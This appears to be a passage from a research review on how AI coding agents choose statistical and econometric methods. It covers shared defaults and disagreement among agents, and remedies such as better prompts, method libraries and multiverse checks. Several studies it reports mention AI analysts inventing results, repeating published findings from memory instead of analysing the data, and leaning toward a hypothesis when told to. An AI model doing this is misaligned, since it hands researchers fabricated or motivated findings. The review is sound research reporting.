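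Varied methods do not guarantee independent conclusions, either. In another version of the task, the researchers told the agents to select the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis. Claude Code then judged the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while its share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 19% to 26%. Counting methods would have missed most of this change. Codex judged the hypothesis supported in 5 runs, up from 3.

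### Shared measures in financial research

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) found both wide disagreement and a strong shared default. They gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a fund that follows the S&P 500 share index. The agents tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, including changes in its efficiency and trading volume. All 150 fitted a trend over time with OLS. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of human teams instead calculated relative changes, which no agent did.

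Gao and Xiao note that their instructions asked for an average change per year, which favours a trend regression. Losing the other approach may not matter much, because it had produced widely scattered estimates among the human teams. Menkveld (2026), discussing a separate comparison of AI and human analyses, reports that some human estimates were beyond −100,000%, while no AI estimates were that extreme. He calls this a benevolent kind of AI error, because it undoes a bias. Relative changes can produce such figures when the starting value is close to zero, as when a fall from 0.001 to −1 gives a change of −100,100%. In such a case, less variety could mean fewer useless estimates.

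The agents disagreed much more about what to measure. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares. When Gao and Xiao repeated the task with 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points for the Claude agents and 1.7 for the Codex agents. Someone who saw only the Codex analyses would find close agreement, without learning that the direction of the trend depends on the unit.

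Defaults also differed between models from the same company. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, which shows how well one price change predicts the next. Every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used variance ratios, which compare price movements over shorter and longer periods. A field that used both models would therefore use a wider variety of methods than one that used either alone.

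Gao and Xiao then let the agents revise their work. Written reviews by other agents hardly changed the spread of estimates. The agents then read the five highest-rated reports, and 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratios in those reports. Within groups that converged on a measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation, because the agents gave no analytical reason for many of their changes.

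This resembles the feared loop, except that the agents copied what they read during the task, without any new training. An agent that searches the web before choosing a method could pick up a fashionable one the same way. But reading did not always reduce variety. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

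### Wide disagreement among AI analysts

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports much larger differences in conclusions. The researchers ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, using two Claude models and two Qwen models. One dataset came from a well-known study of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, another from a trial of AI help for programmers, and the third from surveys of American voters. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for problems such as invented results.

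Estimates from the remaining analyses of the voter data ranged from negative to positive. The differences came from choices such as which characteristics to adjust for, which kind of regression to use and whether to combine survey years. The researchers had specified the quantity to estimate, so the analysts were not simply answering different questions. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) likewise found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same data, though it covers only one task.

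These results count against the idea that every model runs the same analysis every time. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because Bertran and colleagues designed the experiment to produce variety by setting the temperature to 1.0 and giving the analysts five personas, from sceptics to analysts determined to find support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most determined personas, depending on the dataset. Thousands of users who send the same neutral request to one model would probably see less variety.

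Estimates can also disagree when the choice of methods is narrow. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents all used OLS, yet disagreed about whether trading had risen or fallen. Very different methods, in turn, often give similar answers when the data are clear. A study of homogenization therefore has to count the methods themselves rather than infer their variety from the spread of the results.

In some pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some analysts repeated the published findings from memory instead of analysing the referee data, which suggests a more direct effect of exposure. The full experiment's auditor checked for this, but it was itself a Claude model and may have shared some of the analysts' blind spots.

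### How the baseline changes the verdict

A researcher has to decide how much agreement to expect before concluding that models agree too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this decision can determine the result. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%.

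Now suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, which still averages 70%. Even if the models are independent on every individual question, they agree on

easy: 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

hard: 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5%

The models' average agreement is 70.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points above the simple baseline of 58% but no higher than expected under a baseline that allows for difficulty.

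Jo and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They examined 72 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Once they allowed for the difficulty of the questions, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so the data alone are not enough to determine which baseline is right.

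Some datasets clearly call for one method. If eligibility for a programme depends on a test-score cutoff, most competent analysts would use regression discontinuity. They would agree because the method suits the data, and more variety would mean more mistakes. Researchers therefore need to account for how well a method suits the data before they treat agreement as homogenization.

The choice of models in a study also affects whether it detects shared habits. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all of them shared made a question look hard. They saw no unusual agreement among OpenAI's models until they added models from other developers to the comparison. Similarly, comparing Claude Code only with itself could hide a habit that comparing it with Codex or human analysts would reveal.

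Using human teams as the baseline avoids some of these problems, but Jo and colleagues point out that a researcher must still choose which people to compare with and what kind of diversity matters. The teams in the immigration project knew that many others were analysing the same data. Authors who expect journal reviewers to demand a standard method might choose less varied methods, so agents could look more diverse by comparison.

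The figures from Alizadeh and colleagues show how much the choice of population matters. In a field with equal numbers of specifications from two groups, a quarter of pairs fall within the first group, a quarter fall within the second, and half contain one specification from each. Treating the reported medians as averages gives a rough overall similarity for several possible fields.

| Source of the specifications | Approximate similarity |
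|---|---|
| Human teams only | 0.45 |
| Half human teams, half Claude Code | 0.42 |
| Half human teams, half Codex | 0.51 |
| Half Claude Code, half Codex | 0.56 |
| Codex only | 0.70 |

Adding Claude Code to the human teams would make this field slightly more varied, because its specifications differ from theirs. Adding Codex would make it less varied, as would replacing the human teams with an even mix of the two agents.

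## Remedies and how well they work

A remedy helps only if it addresses the reason the model used the wrong method. A model that lacks information about the right method needs documentation. One that codes it badly needs worked examples, tested packages and a chance to run the code. If the model can code the right method but defaults to another, the user or developer has to make it compare the two. Researchers have tested the first two kinds of remedy on statistical tasks, but the third mostly on programming languages, creative writing and simple lists.

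### Asking the model to compare its options first

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Twist and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder on the five projects they considered poorly suited to Python. They added one of three instructions to each request: to think step by step about which language to use and why, to double-check the reasoning for the choice before writing code, or to rank the best languages and use the ranking to decide.

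Without these additions, the language a model used most was also its top recommendation in 3 of the 10 combinations of model and project. With them, the two matched in 23 of 30 cases. The table shows the share of responses that used Python in the five combinations where it had been the most-used language.

| Model and project | No addition | Step by step | Double-check | List first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
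| GPT-4o-mini, trading platform | 100% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, parallel processing library | 99% | 6% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, system-level program | 81% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, web server | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, trading platform | 100% | 27% | 6% | 10% |

These are large effects for one sentence, especially since changing the temperature had never changed the most-used language. The models were evidently able to name other languages for these projects and had used Python partly because the request didn't prompt them to compare languages.

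However, the trial measured only whether the models followed their own recommendations. Nobody ran the code to see whether the programs improved, and a model that switches from Python to a language it writes less well may produce a worse program. For the parallel processing library, GPT-4o-mini moved mostly to Rust, its second recommendation, which it had not used at all before. Qwen-2.5-Coder had always written that library in C++, its top recommendation. When told to think step by step, it used C++ in 42% of responses and Rust in 4%, and the rest used some other language or contained no code. Both models date from 2024, and many newer ones reason before they answer, so the instruction may now make less difference.

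Changing the wording had less effect on the choice of library. Twist and colleagues told the same two models to use only Python's standard library unless they strictly needed something else. The models then imported fewer outside libraries, but the ones they did import still came from the same well-known group.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling along with their account of familiarity bias. In this method, the user asks the model for several answers at once. The standard prompt is a request for five responses, each with a probability, and can include an instruction to keep every probability below 10%. The reasoning is that a tuned model gives its most typical reply to any request, which is one particular joke when the user asks for a joke but a spread of different jokes when the user asks for a distribution.

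In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Zhang and colleagues also used a poetry task to test one family of open models at different stages of post-training. The base model scored 45% for diversity. After preference training, the score was 11% with direct requests and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, and the standard version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, mainly in the smaller models.

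The test closest to technical work used Verbalized Sampling to write 1,000 competition mathematics problems for training small models. The models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics benchmarks before this training. Training on problems from direct requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on problems from Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1%. Variety clearly helped, as it should in a set of practice problems, but an analysis usually needs one suitable method.

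Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' test, asking for a plain list of problems raised the average to 34.3%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request scored 93% on coverage of the valid answers, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 78%. For a small Llama model, the scores were 92% and 89%.

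A more basic problem for statistical code is that Verbalized Sampling aims to recover the frequencies the model learned in pretraining, which can differ from how often each method is suitable. In the earlier example, the old regression suits 70 of 100 requests, makes up 80% of the training text and gets used 95 times. If Verbalized Sampling worked perfectly, it would reduce the 95 uses to 80. This would remove the 15 excess uses that the model added but leave the 10 that came from the training text.

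The analyses could even get worse. Suppose the model draws a method at random, without regard to the data. The chance that the method suits the request is then

at a 95% share: 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 68%

at an 80% share: 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 62%

at an even split: 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 50%

If the model chooses a method without considering the data, more variety means more mistakes, because it would be right most often by always picking the method that suits most requests. Multiple answers are useful only if someone compares them with the data before choosing. Asking once for five different methods is a better way to find alternatives than repeating the original request. If the model picks the popular method 95% of the time, five separate tries would include the newer estimator only 23% of the time.

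### Stating the target before asking for code

A user can also narrow the model's choice of method by describing the problem better. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends an approach called forward engineering. The researcher first writes down the quantity to estimate, including which units and periods it covers and how to weight them. The researcher then states the assumptions needed to recover that quantity from the data, and only then chooses an estimator. Researchers usually do the reverse, fitting a familiar regression and working out afterwards what its coefficient means.

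The order matters because the target can rule out an estimator. In the example with units E, L and N, the TWFE regression gave the right immediate effect but half the overall average.

A weak prompt for the minimum-wage study leaves all of this open:

> Here is a panel of US states with teenage employment and minimum wages. Write R code to estimate the effect of raising the minimum wage on employment.

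An improved prompt might read:

> The file has yearly teenage employment for 50 states. Some states raised their minimum wage, in different years, and kept it higher. Others never raised it. I want the average effect on employment in the states that raised it, over all the years after each increase, with every treated state-year counted equally. The effect may grow over time, so do not use states that have already raised their wage as controls.
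>
> Before writing any code, count how many states first raised their wage in each year and how many never did. Then describe three estimators that could recover this average. For each one, give its main assumption, its comparison group and one reason it might fail on these data. Recommend one and wait for my decision.

The sentence about controls probably helps more than the one about different years, because warnings against using treated units as controls appear mostly in text about the newer methods. The user can see from the counts whether enough untreated states remain for comparison and whether some groups are too small to adjust for many characteristics. Asking for three estimators helps a user who doesn't know the alternatives, and having the model pause before it writes the code keeps it from choosing an estimator on its own.

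Nobody appears to have tested a pair of prompts like this on staggered adoption. The nearest evidence comes from *CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how much a stated design helps. Nine models read descriptions of 23 real studies and committed to a design for each before seeing any data. Each design had to include the target quantity, comparison group, timing and treatment of standard errors. The models then wrote code to apply their designs to simulated data with the same structure as each study. In a second version, the researchers replaced the model's design with a reference design and its technical conventions.

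The estimate and its standard error both matched the reference in 15.0% of the simulated datasets with the models' own designs, and in 51.5% with the reference design. Matches on the estimate alone rose from 21.1% to 53.6%, so the gain did not come only from how the standard errors were computed.

With the reference design, almost half of the datasets still had no correct result, mostly because the code failed to run. Where both versions ran, the match rate rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. The models had one attempt each and could not see error messages, so an agent that can revise its script would probably do much better, as the agents in Galiani and colleagues' experiment did.

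Claude-based agents helped build the reference designs, and the two Claude models in the test matched them most often. Without those two models, the match rate rose from 9.3% to 39.4%, so most of the effect remained. The effect was weaker on six studies the researchers added later, where the rate rose from 6.1% to 24.1%. On the last two of these, only the Claude models benefited. A stated design therefore seems to help, and to help more when the model better understands the conventions behind it.

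Stating the design also shifts risk to the user, because a model may carry out a mistaken design without objecting. Naming the estimator shifts the most risk. It prevents the model's habits from determining the choice, and in Cunningham's experiment it also stopped agents from switching methods after reading papers that reported job losses. But it doesn't help a researcher who habitually uses the old regression.

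### Documentation and project instructions

When a model doesn't know a method, documentation can supply the missing knowledge, but a better description of the data can't. The usage examples in *NovelAPIBench* and the search tool for R packages in *DARE* both supplied such knowledge.

Tools that retrieve documentation help with a method once the agent has decided to look it up. An agent that searches for "two-way fixed effects" will find good documentation and may correctly implement the wrong estimator. A search that describes the structure of the data, such as "policy adopted at different dates with growing effects", is more likely to turn up an alternative.

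Teams can also write their decisions down once instead of repeating them in every prompt. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, describes guidance files, which are text files of project conventions and commands. The software that runs the agent automatically adds these files to the model's input. A research group could use one to require a table of adoption dates before any difference-in-differences analysis, or to specify a package and its version. An unsuitable version can lead to hours of debugging, as Cunningham found with the newer estimator.

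A guidance file can keep recommending an outdated method, and a file that many groups copy becomes a new shared default. Agents also don't always follow the instructions in these files. Trehan and Chopra's agents kept going back to familiar tools after being told to use others, so a user still has to check which package the final script loads.

Stronger wording in prompts may make models less likely to write custom code. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) used prompts that required an agent to read a supplied library's examples and documentation before writing anything. One version also required the agent to reread every function it had written and delete any that the library already provided. A similar instruction might have prevented some of the mistakes in the weighting scripts that Codex wrote from scratch for Perrett and colleagues' competition. But it would be counterproductive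 if the supplied library contained only the old regression.

### A fixed library of methods

Some developers go further and give the agent a library of tested functions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI Master Econometrics?*, using the open-source framework MetaGPT to build their agent. The agent's library contains Python functions for ordinary and panel regressions, instrumental variables, difference-in-differences, regression discontinuity and methods based on the probability of treatment. Each function comes with a description of its purpose, inputs and outputs.

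The agent breaks a user's question into steps based on templates for standard econometric work, such as checking trends from before a policy began. For each step, it selects a function, writes and runs code that calls the function, and revises the code after errors. It also keeps the data and earlier results in memory, so the user can ask for changes in later messages.

Chen and colleagues tested the agent on doctoral coursework and on analyses from published papers. They compared it with language models that wrote Python or Stata code directly and with a general agent that had no econometric library.

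| | Econometrics agent | Comparison systems |
|---|---|---|
| Results replicated, coursework | above 66% | 33% |
| Results replicated, published papers | above 40% | 30% |

The agent also completed nearly all of the tasks, while direct code generation completed fewer than half of the complex ones. Most of this improvement did not carry over to published papers, where the agent still failed to replicate more than half. Newer models write better econometric code without such a library, so the advantage may now be smaller.

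A library of reliable functions addresses weak coding. Chen and colleagues explain that it limits the agent's possible errors to selecting a tool and calling it, but popularity bias affects that selection. The library could make the bias worse, because the researchers chose popular methods for it. If its difference-in-differences function ran a two-way fixed effects (TWFE) regression, the agent would use that regression for staggered policies more consistently than a model with no library, and with fewer visible errors. Replication scores wouldn't reveal the problem, since an agent scores well for using TWFE when the published paper used it too.

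But the same design makes the problem easy to fix, because adding a method takes one new function and one description, with no retraining. A maintainer could include the newer estimators, state in each description when the method fails, and make the TWFE function stop with an error when it detects staggered adoption with no untreated units. The choice of method then depends on the maintainer's judgment, which users can inspect, unlike most models' training data.

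### Running many defensible analyses

A researcher can run all the defensible methods and see whether the conclusion changes. This is called a multiverse analysis, and it used to take too much labour for most teams. After their trading-data experiment, Gao and Xiao developed a version for AI agents, called agentic multiverse analysis, which is designed so that no agent checks its own work.

The process starts with a published paper's data and code. One agent reproduces the original estimate, and the process stops if it can't. Another lists every choice the analysis involved and the options for each. A third agent rates the options as valid, questionable or invalid and decides how to test significance before anyone has seen an estimate. A fourth agent writes a script that runs the selected combinations, and a reviewer can block the results until the script is fixed.

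Gao and Xiao applied this to ten papers from a management journal. The agents proposed 1,857 options, 281 of which were rated invalid, and ran 1,755 specifications. Per paper, the median cost was $56 and the median agent time was about three hours. The reviewers found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major ones. One script, for example, labelled an invalid procedure a randomization test, and its output would have looked plausible.

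One of the ten papers had the same problem as the example with E and L. It studied a policy with staggered adoption and reported a significant effect, but the agents found that its estimate came entirely from comparisons with units that already had the policy. Without those comparisons, 78% of the 108 specifications had the opposite sign. None was significant in the published direction and only one was in the opposite direction, so the data gave little support for an effect in either direction.

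Two other papers with staggered adoption had different problems. In one, 95% of the specifications agreed with the published sign, but only 3% were also significant once the standard errors reflected the level at which the policy was assigned. In the other, the treated and comparison groups were already on different trends, and adjusting for this reduced the effect to between a quarter and a third of its published size. Switching from TWFE to a newer estimator would not alone have fixed either problem.

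The method's main weakness is that it can only test options that an agent proposes. Gao and Xiao repeated the process with a model from another company. For the paper with differing trends, the second model never proposed the trend adjustment, and 46% of its specifications supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% in the original assessment. Across all ten papers, the two models gave the same rating to 66% of the options both had listed, and they reached the same overall verdict on six papers. Gao and Xiao advise combining proposals from several models. This reduces the risk of missing an option, but one that is rare in all the models' training data could still be missing from every list.

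The percentages can also mislead because each specification counts once, however similar it is to the others, so a method with many minor variants can outweigh a method with few. The choice of significance test can also change the result. For one paper, no specification passed the test the first model chose, while 38% passed the second model's. For another, 47% of the specifications supported the published conclusion, but nearly all of these also showed an effect before the treatment had begun, so something other than the treatment was producing the results.

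Ten papers, some of them selected deliberately, are too few to show how often published findings are fragile. The method also needs a published estimate to check the reproduction against. A researcher with a new dataset could still use the later steps, but would have to choose the main estimate without a published one for comparison.

### Testing the script on data with a known answer

Simulated datasets provide a reference answer to check a script against, which new data lack. The other part of CausalVerify used 100 simulated datasets, each with a reference estimate, and asked seven models to write R scripts for them. Of the 426 scripts that ran without an error, 66 (15.5%) failed the check. Forty of these returned an estimate more than 50% away from the reference, and the other 26 gave no estimate that the scorer could find. With a stricter limit of 10%, 27.2% failed.

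Neither the model's explanation nor agreement between models was a good substitute for this check. A simple keyword search found the right direction of effect in the model's text for 68% of the correct analyses and 60% of the incorrect ones. In an earlier trial with a regression discontinuity, models from two companies returned the same estimate, 5.075, when the reference was 1.428.

The check misses errors that the reference shares. Zhang, Parra and colleagues point out that the reference is a fixed target for scoring and that other analyses can also be valid. The benchmark also starts after someone has settled the research question and described the data, and it leaves out matching and doubly robust methods, so it can't show whether models overlook methods such as targeted maximum likelihood estimation.

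Researchers can test a model's script by simulating many datasets with the same adoption dates and number of untreated units as the real data, adding an effect that grows over time, and running the script on each one. If the average estimate is far from the true average effect, the method doesn't suit the design, even if the code is clean. This test catches a poor default method that running the script on the real data would miss. It can't show whether the parallel trends assumption holds in the real data, because whoever writes the simulation decides whether it holds in the simulated data.

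### Changing how developers train models

All of these remedies require a user to suspect a problem, but a change in training would help users who don't. Twist and colleagues call for more diverse training data, targeted fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and benchmarks that measure which tools a model chooses, but they didn't test any of these proposals.

The most direct proposal is to rebalance the training text. Nadkarni and colleagues showed that editing the text can shift what a model produces, but nobody seems to have tried this with statistical methods. A developer would also have to allow for later sharpening. If post-training squares the odds, for example, a developer who wants a 70/30 split in the model's output would need a split of about 60/40 in the text.

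Even the right overall proportion of training examples for each method would not ensure that the model uses each method on the right data. Training on matched pairs of examples might work better. In one example of a pair, every state raises its minimum wage in the same year, and the solution uses the old regression. The other example is identical except that the dates differ and the effects grow over time, so the solution uses the newer estimator. To do well on both, the model would have to learn which details matter. Only adding more examples of the newer estimator could lead the model to use that complicated method even in studies where a simple subtraction would do.

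Other training methods are meant to preserve variety in general. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model so that users can steer it toward different kinds of answer. In mathematics and code reasoning, this kept solutions varied during reinforcement learning, whereas models trained on worked examples in the standard way had converged on a few. The variety is meant to let the model explore more approaches and learn which ones succeed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses fine-tuning to correct both too little variety and too much. This is closer to what is needed for choosing methods, but the developer must first know how varied the output should be.

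For reinforcement learning, the reward matters more than variety. A reward for recovering the true effect in simulated data would favour whichever method suits each dataset, unlike a reward for code that merely runs. One dataset isn't enough for this, since chance can move a good estimate away from the truth. In CausalVerify, the reference estimate differed from the effect built into the simulation by at least 10% in 58 of the 100 datasets. Averaging over many datasets would reduce that noise but require more computing.

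Some benchmarks already score the choice of broad research design, including the one by Sawarni and colleagues, but they are hard to score fairly. When CausalVerify's reviewers first compared the models' 187 designs with the reference designs, only 12% had no serious mismatch. The pass rate rose to 75% after the researchers stopped scoring how the designs handled standard errors and stopped counting mismatches that the study descriptions gave too little information to settle. They made these changes after reading the verdicts, although they applied the same rules to every model, and they advise against relying on the 75% figure. Training a model to do well on such a score might mostly teach it the reviewers' conventions.

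### What the authors of a method can do

Econometricians and statisticians who develop a method can't change how companies train models, but they can add to the public text and code that the models learn from. Use of targeted maximum likelihood estimation grew after the release of packages and tutorials, which suggests that such material leads human researchers to adopt a method. No one has tested whether it also changes which method a model uses by default.

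*Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods* is a tutorial that Callaway and Sant'Anna (2025) wrote for their own R package. It is on the site where R users download packages, so people and search tools can find it easily. Near the start, it describes TWFE as by far the leading approach in applied work. This is useful background for a reader, but a model could learn from it that researchers normally use TWFE. Authors could reduce this risk by putting the warning about TWFE next to the regression code and by presenting the newer method's commands together with the data features that call for it.

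Some authors may also want to write instructions for agents. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) set up an experiment in which two language models read five small Python libraries and each wrote 31 versions of a guidance file, AGENTS.md, for every library. There was one version for each combination of five categories of instruction, for a total of 310 files. A file like this can help an agent already working with the library. It is less likely to influence an agent that never considers the library, unless the same information also reaches search results or training data.

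The main objection to these remedies is that they reward promotion over merit. A well-funded group can publish more tutorials than a single statistician with a better method, and a company can do the same for its own product. Language models also make tutorials easy to produce, so authors could publish them in very large numbers. If every group did so, each method's share of the text might barely change while the average quality fell.

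Test cases would be harder to abuse than praise. Authors could publish simulated datasets with known effects, including some where their own method fails, and code that runs the main competitors. Other researchers could check the results, and developers could use the datasets for training or evaluation. This takes more work than writing a tutorial, and authors have little incentive to publicize their method's failures unless journals ask them to. Even then, the authors would choose the simulations, so a fair comparison would need datasets from people with no stake in any of the methods.
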